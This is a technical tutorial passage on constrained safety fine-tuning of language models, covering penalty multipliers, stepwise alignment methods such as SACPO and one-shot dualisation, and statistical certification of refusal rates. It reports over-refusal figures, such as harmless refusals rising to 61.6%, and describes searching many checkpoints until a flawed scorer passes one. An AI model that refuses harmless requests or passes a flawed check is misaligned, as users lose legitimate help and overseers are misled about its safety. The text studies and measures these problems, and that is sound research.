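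Pandit and colleagues' ablation shows how far a trained network can be from the exact solution. With λ = 30, every response scored as safe, but helpfulness fell substantially. In theory, a larger penalty never makes the exact solution less rewarding than the best policy within the limit, so the drop in helpfulness must have come from training, from the KL penalty or from errors in the scores. Pandit and colleagues choose a moderate λ by experiment and don't calculate R_max.

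Certifiable Safe RLHF produced promising results. On 120 new jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's safety training), its cost model scored 106 of its responses as safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. On 1,172 prompts, people preferred its model to Safe RLHF's more often for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the certificate in its name covers only the exact solution's average score under the cost model, not the trained network, and the cost model still scored 14 of the 120 jailbreak responses as unsafe.

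### When to use a penalty weight

An adjustable penalty is usually the easiest method to add to existing training code. The policy step needs only a different score, and the multiplier step takes a few lines of code. CPO and projection methods need a separate gradient for each constraint, while a penalty method can combine all the scores before computing a single gradient. For example, a developer with limits on harmful help, over-refusal and privacy violations would need three multipliers but no extra backward passes through the policy.

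A penalty method also needs no special recovery rule when the model starts outside its limit. If the model refuses only 80% of harmful requests and must refuse 90%, λ rises until refusals increase, and the reward stays in the objective throughout. CPO would ignore the reward during recovery, and a projected update might need a large step. However, a penalty method may take many updates to reach the limit, and no single update is guaranteed to reduce the violation.

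A constrained update is a better choice if violations during training matter, or if the developer can estimate the cost gradient accurately. It can change direction before the model reaches the limit. But in Ray and colleagues' robot experiments, the multiplier methods stayed closer to the cost limit than CPO did, although they earned less reward.

### Signs of trouble

If λ keeps rising while the cost stays above the limit, there may be no policy that satisfies all the constraints. The scorer may also be overstating the cost, as in Han's experiment, or the normalisation may be cancelling the effect of λ. The developer can check the scorer by labelling a few hundred responses by hand, then compare the policy gradients for two values of λ on the same batch. If the gradients are nearly identical, λ has almost no effect. A cap on λ prevents extreme updates, but once λ reaches the cap, the method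 becomes a fixed penalty and the cost may stay above the limit.

If the cost swings around the limit, the cause may be the feedback loop or sampling noise. The feedback loop is more likely if λ repeatedly peaks shortly after the cost does. In that case, smaller policy steps, less averaging of old cost estimates, or optimistic updates can reduce the swings. It also helps to save several models near the end of training, because the cost may be at a high point in its cycle when training stops.

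Over-refusal can rise even while the failure rate looks good, since refusing more requests is often the easiest way to lower that rate. Throughout the run, the developer should track how often the model refuses harmless requests that look risky. If these refusals increase while the failure rate is well below its limit, λ is probably falling too slowly. If they increase while the failure rate is still at its limit, updating λ faster won't help, and over-refusal needs its own limit and multiplier.

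## Aligning for reward and safety in separate stages

Stepwise alignment trains a model for reward and then for safety. In theory, this can produce exactly the same policy as training for both together, even though the safety stage reverses some of the reward stage's gains. The proof is short but requires strict conditions, and the developer still has to find the right weight for the safety stage.

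### Why two stages can equal one

Recall that, without a safety limit, the best policy for the standard objective is

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the policy that the reward stage aims for. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Now substitute this into the objective for any policy π. The terms containing π_ref cancel, which leaves

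E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = −β·KL(π‖π_r) + β·E_x[log Z(x)]

The last term doesn't depend on π, so maximising the objective over a set of permitted policies is the same as finding the permitted policy with the smallest divergence from π_r. The best safe policy is therefore the projection of π_r onto the safe set. This argument holds whatever the shape of the safe set, so it also covers chance constraints and combinations of limits.

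For a linear constraint E[c] ≤ d, the projection has a simple formula. With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the policy has to minimise β·KL(π‖π_r) + λ·E[c]. Up to a constant, this is β times the divergence of π from

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_r(y|x)·exp(−λ·c(x,y)/β)

so π\* is the minimiser. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, gave an early statement of this result for language models.

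Suppose π_r refuses a harmful request 80% of the time and the floor is 95%. The odds of refusal have to rise from 4 to 19, a factor of 4.75, so λ/β is log 4.75, or about 1.56. Every refusal becomes 1.19 times as likely, and every other response becomes a quarter as likely. The model's preferences among different refusals stay the same, as do its preferences among different harmful answers. The divergence from π_r is

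0.95·log(0.95/0.80) + 0.05·log(0.05/0.20) ≈ 0.094 nats

and the safety limit therefore lowers the best achievable objective by 0.094β.

A limit on the average cost over several prompts has a single λ, which multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor for every prompt. Suppose π_r refuses one request 95% of the time and another 65% of the time. Multiplying the odds by about 5.4 raises the average refusal rate to 95%, but the model then refuses the first request 99% of the time and the second only 91% of the time.

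### A fixed price or a fixed distance

In the earlier two-weight example, a joint update gained more reward than a projected one. That doesn't contradict the proof, because the joint update had a fixed trust-region radius, while the proof assumes a fixed coefficient β on the divergence penalty.

A single prompt with three possible responses shows the difference. The reference model gives a curt refusal (reward 0) 47.5% of the time, an explained refusal (reward 1) 47.5% of the time and a harmful answer (reward 2.18) 5% of the time. The refusal floor is again 95%, and β is 1.

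| Policy | Curt refusal | Explained refusal | Harmful answer | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% | 0 |
| After the reward stage | 21.5% | 58.5% | 20% | 0.23 nats |
| After the safety stage | 25.5% | 69.5% | 5% | 0.11 nats |
| Best safe policy within 0.23 nats | 16% | 79% | 5% | 0.23 nats |

Much of the divergence from the reference in the reward stage comes from harmful answers. When the safety stage removes them, the divergence falls by about half. A developer who allows up to 0.23 nats of divergence could use the remainder to make explained refusals more common, as in the last row. This is equivalent to lowering β from 1 to about 0.62 once the safety limit binds.

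At the original β of 1, however, the penalty for the extra divergence outweighs the gain in reward. The stepwise policy has an expected reward of 0.80 and an objective of 0.70, while the policy in the last row has an expected reward of 0.90 and an objective of 0.67. So stepwise training solves the standard problem with a KL penalty, but a developer with a divergence budget may have to repeat it with a smaller β.

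### What else has to hold

The two-stage method requires the penalty to be KL(π‖π_ref), with the trained model first. The stages then multiply the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and exp(−λc/β), and the product of these factors is exp((r − λc)/β), the factor for the combined score r − λc. Wachi and colleagues point out that their theorem relies on this property of exponentials. With KL(π_ref‖π) as the penalty, the best policy is β·π_ref/(κ − r), where κ is a constant for each prompt. Multiplying by a second fraction of this form for safety doesn't give the fraction for the combined score.

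The safety stage also has to measure divergence from π_r. If the developer starts from π_r but keeps π_ref as the reference, the second stage's optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(−λc/β). This policy is safe but doesn't depend on the reward.

The reward stage must also produce the exact π_r. Limited data, incomplete training, or a network that can't represent π_r will leave an error, and the safety stage will then project the wrong policy. The exact solution would leave the policy unchanged on ordinary prompts whose responses all have the same cost. But a neural network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on harmful requests can still increase over-refusal.

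Finally, λ has to be set correctly. In the example with an 80% refusal rate, half the correct value gives a refusal rate of 89.7%, below the floor. Twice the correct value gives 98.9% but reduces reward further.

### SACPO

Wachi and colleagues turned the theorem into a training method called SACPO:

1. Train the reference model on helpfulness data with a KL penalty of β. The result is π_r.
2. Freeze π_r as the new reference model, and train a copy of it on safety data with a penalty of β/λ.

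A larger λ makes it cheaper to move away from π_r, so safety has more influence. With DPO, the loss for a safer response y_w and a less safe response y_l is

−log σ( (β/λ)·[log(π(y_w|x)/π_r(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_r(y_l|x))] )

where σ is the logistic function. The stages can use different prompts and different training methods. For instance, one stage could use KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable and doesn't need pairs.

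A developer can also start from an existing helpful model and run only the safety stage, which produces the safe policy nearest to that model. This policy is the best one for the developer's own reward only if the existing model was already optimal for that reward.

#### The bound on violations

Wachi and colleagues bound how far the final policy can exceed its safety limit. Let u_r and u_g be margins of error for the estimated reward and safety score of a response, λ\* the optimal multiplier and λ̂ the one used. If the policy meets the limit according to the estimated scores, then with high probability

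true violation ≤ E[u_g·exp(2Γ/β)], where Γ = u_r + λ\*·u_g + B·|λ\* − λ̂|

The average is over responses from the optimal policy, and B bounds the size of the scores. The exponential makes the bound very sensitive to errors. For example, with a safety score between 0 and 1, β = 0.1, λ\* = 1 and the correct multiplier, the bound on the violation rises from 0.37 when both margins are 0.05 to about 5,500 when both are 0.25, although the violation can't exceed 1.

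The theorem also assumes that the true reward and safety scores are linear functions of known features of the response. It applies to the exact policy that the estimated scores imply, not to the trained network. A direct statistical test of the final model is much more informative.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, object that SACPO requires the optimal multiplier in advance, and that the error |λ\* − λ̂| can be unbounded. Wachi and colleagues confine both multipliers to a finite range, so the error is finite in any one problem, but the range grows without bound as the safest policy's margin below the cost limit shrinks. Primal-dual DPO updates λ during training, so it doesn't require the optimal multiplier in advance.

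#### The Alpaca-7B experiment

Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on more than 30,000 expert judgements from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tried several combinations of DPO and KTO and a wide range of β/λ values. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B.

Wachi and colleagues tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 red-teaming prompts (requests designed to provoke harmful answers). Earlier work on Safe RLHF had used the same red-teaming prompts for both. Wachi and colleagues found that this made safety-trained models look more helpful than people would judge them to be.

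When models were aligned first for helpfulness and then for safety with DPO, the second stage made them much safer and only slightly less helpful. The resulting models beat Safe RLHF on both measures. Changing β/λ traded helpfulness against safety. Using KTO instead of DPO in the safety stage gave significantly worse results, and Wachi and colleagues don't know why.

The test sets were small. If a model wins on 80% of the 83 safety prompts, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The main results are win rates against the original model, so they don't show whether SACPO can meet a chosen cost limit. In Peng and colleagues' later comparison, SACPO left Llama3.2-3B's average cost above the limit, as would happen if the multiplier were too small.

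#### The order of the stages

Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so in theory the developer could train for safety first. In the experiment, both orders mostly gave comparable models. The largest discrepancy came when safety was trained first and β/λ was 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suspect that the network couldn't represent the required policy or that DPO didn't optimise it well.

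Training for safety last is practical because the developer can measure the refusal rate at the end and, if it misses the limit, repeat only the safety stage with another λ. If safety training comes first, the refusal rate after that stage has to be higher than the final limit, because the reward stage may lower it, and it is hard to know in advance how much higher.

#### Finding the multiplier by averaging weights

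Trying many values of λ requires many training runs. P-SACPO, a variant of the method, needs only one safety run, with λ deliberately set too large, which produces an overcautious model. It then averages that model's weights with those of π_r in several proportions, and the developer chooses among the resulting models.

For exact policies, there is a precise way to mix the two models. The best policy for any λ between 0 and the larger value λ̄ is proportional to

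π_r(y|x)^(1−t) · π_λ̄(y|x)^t, where t = λ/λ̄

Suppose π_r refuses a request 80% of the time and the overcautious model refuses it 99.5% of the time. A mixture with t = 0.40 refuses it 95% of the time. This formula averages log-probabilities, but P-SACPO averages model weights, which could give a different refusal rate at the same t. The developer therefore has to test each mixture.

Wachi and colleagues tried mixing proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%. The mixtures did better than averaging a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety. In Du and colleagues' experiments, primal-dual DPO outperformed SACPO and roughly matched P-SACPO, which they note has no theoretical guarantee.

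### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the search over models by calculating λ before they train anything. Their approach, one-shot dualisation, relies on the fact that the best policy for each λ has a known formula. Substituting that formula into the objective gives the dual function

D(λ) = β·E_x[ log E_{y∼π_ref}[ exp((r(x,y) − λ·(c(x,y) − d))/β) ] ]

The optimal multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises D. D is convex and has one variable per constraint, regardless of how many weights the model has. Its slope at λ is d minus the expected cost of the best policy for that λ. If that expected cost exceeds d, the slope is negative and the optimal λ is larger.

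All the averages are over responses from the reference model, so the developer can estimate them from one fixed sample:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt with the reference model, and score them for reward and cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, weight each response by exp((r − λc)/β), and rescale the weights for each prompt to sum to one.
3. Compare the weighted average cost with the limit. Raise λ if the cost is too high, lower it if the cost is below the limit, and repeat from step 2.
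4. Train the language model once on r − λc, using the final λ.

In the three-response example, this procedure would find λ = 1.56 without training either π_r or the safe policy. The developer can also change the limit or β and recalculate λ from the same scores. Li and colleagues say the approach makes training more stable in practice, since λ stays fixed while the policy learns. The formula also extends to penalties other than KL(π‖π_ref), because the policy trains on reward and cost together in a single stage.

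Huang and colleagues developed two versions, MoCAN and PECAN. MoCAN scores responses with separate reward and safety models, then trains with DPO on preferences generated from the combined score. PECAN needs no scoring models. It trains one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, then infers the scores from how much training changed the probability each model assigns to a response.

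To test MoCAN, they generated 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with Alpaca-7B and scored them with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They then chose eight safety targets, from 1.4 points below the reference model's average score to 5.4 points above it, calculated λ for each and trained the corresponding models. The calculation predicted the measured safety improvements well, and the trained models came close to their targets. This is more direct evidence about meeting safety limits than SACPO's win rates. But the targets were average scores from the same cost model that supplied the training signal, so the results are weak evidence about refusal rates.

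GPT-4 Turbo also compared the models with the original Alpaca-7B. At any given level of helpfulness, MoCAN was safer than the other methods tested, including Safe RLHF's first model and DPO models trained for a single objective. PECAN did slightly worse, mainly because the changes in log-probability measured helpfulness and safety inaccurately.

### When the sample misses important responses

The calculation can only reweight sampled responses, which is a problem if the reference model rarely refuses. Suppose it refuses each harmful request 1% of the time, and the developer wants a 90% refusal rate. The best policy could reach that rate by raising the log-odds of refusal by 6.8. But with 128 responses per prompt, about 28% of prompts will have no refusals in the sample, so the estimated refusal rate can't exceed about 72% for any λ. As a result, λ keeps rising and the target looks impossible.

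Rare responses with high rewards can cause the opposite error. Suppose the reference model almost always refuses a request, but gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. If that answer earns 1 more unit of reward than a refusal and β is 0.1, the policy π_r gives it 69% of the time. A sample of 128 responses from the reference model has about a 1% chance of containing it. The calculation will therefore usually set the safety penalty to zero, even though the exact optimum with no penalty would be very unsafe.

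Huang and colleagues saw the first kind of error in their experiments. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimated λ was too large, especially for strict safety targets. About 600 prompts were enough for a stable estimate if the targets were reasonably large, so adding responses helped more than adding prompts.

Errors in the scores also matter more when the policy has to move far from the reference. If ε is the root-mean-square error in the difference between two responses' safety scores, measured on the reference model's responses, the final policy misses its safety target by at most

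(ε/√2)·(1 + √E_ref[(π/π_ref)²])

where the average is over the reference model's responses. If only the overall refusal rate changes, raising it from 80% to 95% gives a bound of about 1.5ε, while raising it from 1% to 90% gives about 7ε. The bound assumes exact optimisation and true averages, so it doesn't cover the sampling problem above.

Du and colleagues criticise Huang and colleagues' theory for assuming that the truly optimal policy also satisfies the limits according to the estimated scores, which is hard to verify. The proof, though, needs this assumption only for the guarantee on reward, not for the safety bound.

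The developer can guard against missing responses by training with the calculated multiplier λ, sampling from the new model, and recalculating λ with those samples included. This gives up the method's main advantage, which is that it needs only one training run. The new sample also includes only responses the trained model has learned to give, so it may still miss some that further training would make common.

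### Limits on the final answer

When a model reasons before answering, the developer may want to limit how often it gives a harmful final answer, whatever reasoning leads to it. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) applies the projection to this case. Let y be the full response, including its reasoning, and let z(y) be the final answer extracted from it. Among the policies π that satisfy E[c(z(y))] ≤ d, the projection selects the one with the smallest divergence KL(π‖π_0) from a starting model π_0.

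This is the safety stage of stepwise alignment with π_0 in place of π_r, so the solution is again an exponential reweighting:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x)·exp(−λ·c(z(y)))

The constraint multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that depends only on the final answer. If a harmful answer becomes a quarter as likely, every line of reasoning that leads to it also becomes a quarter as likely. The constraint therefore changes how often the model gives each answer, but not how it reasons when it gives that answer.

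The training algorithm, Safety-GRPO, uses −λ·c as the reward and raises λ when the average cost exceeds the limit. Mohri and colleagues didn't test Safety-GRPO. Their experiments cover an artificial task and methods for making a model's answers more consistent on maths and general-knowledge questions.

As described, Safety-GRPO also has the normalisation problem that Han found, so λ has almost no effect on the update when there is only one constraint. With several constraints, the update depends on the multipliers' relative sizes but not on their overall size. The algorithm would need a different scaling for λ to control how strongly it enforces the limit.

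## Checking what is guaranteed after training

Most of the guarantees so far apply to an exact solution or an idealised update, not to the network that training produces. Once training ends, though, the model is fixed, and the developer can measure its divergence from the reference model. This divergence limits how far the refusal rate can have moved. The developer can also test refusals directly on new prompts.

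### From divergence to refusals

Let p be the reference model's refusal rate on a harmful prompt and q the trained model's. Every response either is a refusal or isn't, so the divergence splits into three parts:

KL(π‖π_ref) = kl(q‖p) + q·K_refuse + (1 − q)·K_other

Here kl(q‖p) = q·log(q/p) + (1 − q)·log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the divergence between two coin flips with probabilities q and p of heads. K_refuse measures how differently the two models word their refusals, and K_other does the same for all other responses. Neither can be negative, so if KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ ε, then kl(q‖p) ≤ ε. The bound also holds for average refusal rates over a set of prompts if the divergence is averaged over the same prompts.

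*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to derive Pinsker's inequality, the simpler bound from the first section. The table compares the two bounds for a reference model that refuses 95% of harmful requests. Each cell gives the lowest refusal rate the trained model could have.

| Divergence on harmful prompts | Coin-flip bound | Pinsker's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 92.7% | 90.0% |
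| 0.021 nats | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| 0.1 nats | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| 0.4 nats | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| 1 nat | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| 3 nats | 0% | 0% |

Pinsker's inequality is looser because it ignores the starting rate p.

Discarding all of the reference model's refusals and rescaling the remaining probabilities would produce a model like the one in the last row. Lee and colleagues prove that confining a model to responses with total probability α under the reference model requires a KL divergence of at least −log α nats, and this construction meets that bound exactly. The reference model gives non-refusals 5% of the time, so the divergence is log 20, or about 3.0 nats. Over a 500-token response, that averages only 0.006 nats per token. The text would also look normal, because the reference model already gives each of these answers occasionally.

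The same inequality gives the minimum divergence needed to change a rate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show that teaching a model to solve a maths problem it rarely gets right requires a large shift in its distribution. Raising the refusal rate from 60% to 95% takes at least 0.33 nats, so a model that starts at 60% cannot reach a 95% floor within a budget of 0.2 nats on the same prompts.

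If the developer measures KL(π_ref‖π) instead, the limit becomes kl(p‖q) ≤ ε. With a budget of one nat, refusals can then fall to about 29%, but they cannot reach zero under any finite budget.

### Averages over all prompts

Divergence is usually averaged over a mixture of prompts, most of them harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, for example, limits the average divergence over the whole prompt distribution. Suppose 5% of prompts are harmful and the average divergence is 0.02 nats. If the model's answers to harmless prompts haven't changed, the divergence on harmful prompts is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 nats, which allows the refusal rate on those prompts to fall from 95% to 66.5%. If only 1% of prompts are harmful, an average of 0.03 nats would allow the model to stop refusing them entirely.

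Measuring divergence separately on harmful prompts, as recommended earlier, avoids this problem. Even then, a divergence limit tight enough to protect refusals would also prevent harmless changes, such as dropping one of two refusal wordings, which produced a divergence of 0.69 nats in the first section's example. It is better to constrain refusals directly and use the divergence limit to keep the model near responses that the scorers can rate reliably.

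Divergence from a different model can give a more useful guarantee. In THINKSAFE, the model generates responses under an instruction to refuse harmful requests, a safety classifier filters them, and the model trains on the accepted ones. Suppose that on some prompt KL(target‖π) = κ, where the target is the filtered distribution of responses and π is the trained model. The classifier would then reject at most a fraction 1 − e^(−κ) of π's responses to that prompt. This limit is 4.9% at κ = 0.05 and 63% at κ = 1. To find κ, the developer would have to measure the loss on new samples from the target, rather than use the training loss, and subtract the target's entropy.

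### Testing on held-out prompts

The developer can test the final model directly, without an argument about divergence, using prompts set aside before training. The developer samples the model's responses to these prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost. This bound, not just the sample average, must be below the limit.

HC-RLHF, the method of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, builds this test into the training algorithm:

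1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. Train a candidate model with a Lagrange multiplier. The constraint is deliberately pessimistic: the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must be at most τ, the cost limit.
3. Sample and score the candidate's responses to the m test prompts. Calculate U = (average cost) + t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t distribution.
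4. If U ≤ τ, return the candidate. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found", and the developer might then keep the old model.

The design follows the "Seldonian" framework from *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017). The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour and a tolerance δ, and the algorithm must satisfy Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. The guarantee is probabilistic because the algorithm uses only a random sample of data, which may be unrepresentative. In 200 simulated trials of insulin treatment, the paper's algorithm never returned a policy that made dangerously low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

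The guarantee limits the fraction of runs that return an unsafe model, but the fraction of returned models that are unsafe can be higher. Suppose 100 runs produce 90 candidates slightly over the safety limit and 10 well within it. With δ = 0.10, the test may pass 9 of the 90 and nearly all of the 10. Almost half the returned models would then be unsafe, even though only 9% of runs returned an unsafe model. Pessimistic training helps by making safe candidates more common.

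#### Results

The first experiment trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on samples of 1,000 prompts, with a cost limit of 0 and δ = 0.10. Every candidate passed the test, and none proved unsafe on a large held-out set. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would show, at 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below 9.5%, just enough to support the 10% claim. But because no candidate proved unsafe, the experiment provides little evidence of how well the test catches unsafe candidates.

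The pessimistic constraint probably explains the perfect record. With a batch of 128 responses, 4,000 test prompts and δ = 0.10, it requires a margin of about half a standard deviation of the cost, while the final test requires only about 0.02 standard deviations. A candidate that satisfies the constraint therefore has a much larger margin than the test requires, and may have a lower reward as a result.

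The second experiment used Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts and 4,000 test prompts. HC-RLHF met all five limits tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Each limit had only one run. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o-mini preferred HC-RLHF's answer for harmlessness 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29%, with ties in the rest. For helpfulness, the figures were 55% and 30%.

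HC-RLHF certifies a limit on the average learned cost, not on the refusal rate. It omits the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point, and trains its cost model only on comparisons between responses. Adding 5 to every cost would leave those comparisons unchanged, so the training data doesn't establish that a cost of zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones. The certified limit can therefore lack a clear meaning even when the test is statistically valid.

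### How many prompts a test needs

A refusal test is easier to interpret, since each response either fails or doesn't. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. With n = 300 and f = 1%, this is about 5%. So if there are no failures in 300 prompts, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after n prompts with no failures is about 3/n.

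When there are some failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple bound, which the HC-RLHF paper offers as an alternative to the t-test. With confidence 1 − δ,

true refusal rate ≥ observed rate − √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

Certifying a 95% refusal rate from an observed 97% requires a margin of 0.02. At 95% confidence, this takes log(20)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 3,750 prompts.

Hoeffding's inequality requires more prompts than necessary here because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at a refusal rate of 50%. The Chernoff bound, which uses the coin-flip divergence from above, requires n·kl(0.97‖0.95) ≥ log 20, or about 610 prompts. An exact binomial calculation requires only about 400, of which 12 may be failures. Standard statistical software can do this calculation, so there is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a refusal rate.

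These figures assume that the model scores 97% in the test. A model whose true rate is 97% will score lower about half the time, so the developer needs roughly 900 prompts for a 90% chance of passing the test. With the developer's original 90% floor and 1,000 prompts, an observed rate of 92% is enough under the exact calculation, while Hoeffding's inequality requires about 94%.

The t-test is unsuitable when failures are rare. If a sample contains no failures, its standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate is also zero. A model with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of producing no failures on 100 prompts, and the t-test would then imply that it never fails. HC-RLHF's graded costs reduce this problem, but its guarantee still depends on the assumption that the average cost follows a normal distribution.

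All these calculations require independent prompts. Three hundred variations on 30 templates may give the developer little more information than 30 independent prompts. Sampling ten responses to each prompt measures the model's behavior on those prompts more precisely, but doesn't increase the number of independent prompts.

Over-refusal needs its own test because a test on harmful requests doesn't detect it. In the THINKSAFE experiments, training Qwen3-1.7B on plain refusals cut harmful answers on the StrongReject benchmark from 36.1% to 5.8%, but raised refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest from 1.2% to 61.6%. To certify both rates with 95% overall confidence, the developer can run each test at 97.5% confidence.

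### Testing several models

A developer who tests 20 checkpoints and keeps one that passes has 20 chances to get a pass by luck. If all 20 are exactly at the limit and each test has a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64% if the tests are independent. Reusing the same prompts correlates the results, which usually lowers this chance but doesn't remove the problem.

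The simplest correction divides δ by the number of tests. For 20 tests with an overall error rate of 5%, each test can have an error rate of at most 0.25%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, this raises the required number of prompts from about 3,750 to 7,500. The required number grows only logarithmically with the number of tests, so 100 tests would need about 9,500 prompts.

This correction also covers a developer who gets "No Solution Found", retrains and tries again, if the total number of attempts is fixed in advance and the developer learns from the test only that the model failed. If the developer reads the failed prompts and adds similar ones to the training data, the test set has influenced training, so the next model needs new test prompts.

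The developer can avoid the correction in two ways. One is to choose a checkpoint using one set of prompts and test only that checkpoint on another set. The other, if the models have a natural order, is to test them from the most cautious to the most helpful, stop at the first failure and keep the last model that passed. This procedure can keep an unsafe model only if the first unsafe model in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most δ, so every test can use the full δ. The weight mixtures in P-SACPO suit this procedure because the developer can fix their order before looking at the test results.

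### Safety during training

Testing the final model doesn't show that earlier versions were safe. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies a stricter requirement, SafeX-RLHF, under which every policy that generates responses during training must meet the safety limits, including the slightly altered policies used to estimate gradients.

The method maximises

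(expected reward) + η·Σ_i log(m_i)

where m_i is the margin by which the policy satisfies limit i, and η is a small positive number. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, which pushes the policy away from the limit. Each update has three steps:

1. The current model answers a set of prompts. Evaluators judge whether each answer is safe, and the algorithm calculates a lower confidence bound on each margin.
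2. Randomly altered copies of the model answer the same prompts with the same random seeds. Evaluators compare the paired answers, and the algorithm estimates from these comparisons how reward and safety change with the weights.
3. The algorithm moves the weights, with a step short enough that no margin can shrink by more than half.

If each update's estimates are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ, then all the policies in a run of T updates are safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ. This is the Bonferroni correction used for repeated tests. For 300 updates and an overall error rate of 5%, δ can be at most about 0.00017.

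The theorem has several other conditions:

- The starting policy satisfies every limit by a known margin.
- The developer knows how evaluators' judgements depend on the underlying scores.
- The probabilities change smoothly with the weights, and the developer knows bounds on how fast.
- Near any limit, some small weight change improves all the nearly violated limits together.

The last condition may fail when one limit covers harmful help and another covers over-refusal, if every change that reduces one increases the other.

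The guaranteed margin is also tiny, at η times a constant that is at most 0.083 for one limit and about 0.00001 for three. Halving the allowed loss of reward multiplies the leading term in the required number of human judgements by 256, and another term grows with the fifth power of the number of trainable weights.

The language-model experiment therefore trained only eight weights, in adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Simulated evaluators based their judgements on Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. Over 300 updates and three runs, no training policy had a negative estimated margin, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A comparison method with a Lagrange multiplier reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies had negative estimated margins. Each run of the safer method used about 157 million simulated judgements, which would be impossible to collect from people.

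The results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The experiment used δ = 0.1 for each of 300 updates, so the guaranteed probability, 1 − Tδ, is −29. It also replaced the known smoothness bounds with multiples of measured values. The smallest estimated margin was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so that policy may have been slightly unsafe.

### What each guarantee covers

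The table compares these guarantees with those from earlier sections.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | When it applies | Main assumptions | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence limit | Refusal rate on the measured prompts | Any fixed model | True divergence on those prompts is within the limit | Averaging over harmless prompts |
| CPO and PCPO | Expected cost after an update | Each update | Exact solution of the surrogate problem | Linearisation, sampling noise, long responses |
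| Chance-constrained projection | Share of stored safe responses that become much less likely | Throughout training | Exact gradients, infinitely small steps | Small batches, harmful answers with new wording |
| Large fixed penalty | Average learned cost | Exact optimum | Penalty large enough for the range of rewards | Incomplete optimisation |
| SACPO | Excess cost of the final policy | After both stages | Linear scores with known error margins | Score errors, which the bound magnifies exponentially |
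| Optimistic multiplier updates | Distance from the best safe policy | Last model of the run | Exact policy updates, a strictly feasible policy | Approximation by a neural network |
| HC-RLHF | Chance of returning a model with too high an average learned cost | After training | Independent prompts, normally distributed average | Uncounted retests, a misplaced zero point |
| Exact binomial test | Failure rate | After training | Independent prompts, correct labels, one fixed model | Uncounted retests, labelling errors |
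| SafeX-RLHF | Average safety score of every policy used | Throughout training | Safe start, known smoothness bounds, an escape direction near each limit | Wrong constants, δ too large for the number of updates |

Tests run after training rely on the weakest assumptions, most of which the developer can control. The tests work for any training method because they treat the model as a black box. Using a training method backed by a theorem can make the model more likely to pass, but the theorem doesn't replace the test.

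### How a valid certificate can mislead

#### Scorer errors

A certificate based on an automatic scorer applies only to the failure rate calculated from the scorer's labels, which can differ from the true rate. If the scorer detects half of all harmful answers and raises no false alarms, an observed failure rate of 3% means a true rate of 6%.

Checking the scorer with another language model may not reveal the problem. Rao and colleagues had human experts recheck maths answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the accepted answers on problems where the model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, and 49% where it had needed five to eight. On the problems that needed five to eight attempts, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model rejected 24.4% of the accepted answers, and a 72-billion-parameter general model rejected only 12.6%. The experiment didn't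 involve refusals, but a similar effect could arise when a developer searches through many models for one that a safety scorer accepts.

Human labels can extend the certificate to true failures. The true failure rate is at most the failure rate measured by the scorer plus the share of scorer-approved responses that are failures. If people check 500 randomly chosen approved responses and find no failures, that share is at most about 0.7% at 97.5% confidence. If the developer also bounds the scorer-measured rate at 97.5% confidence, the sum of the two bounds limits the true failure rate with 95% confidence.

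#### New and adversarial prompts

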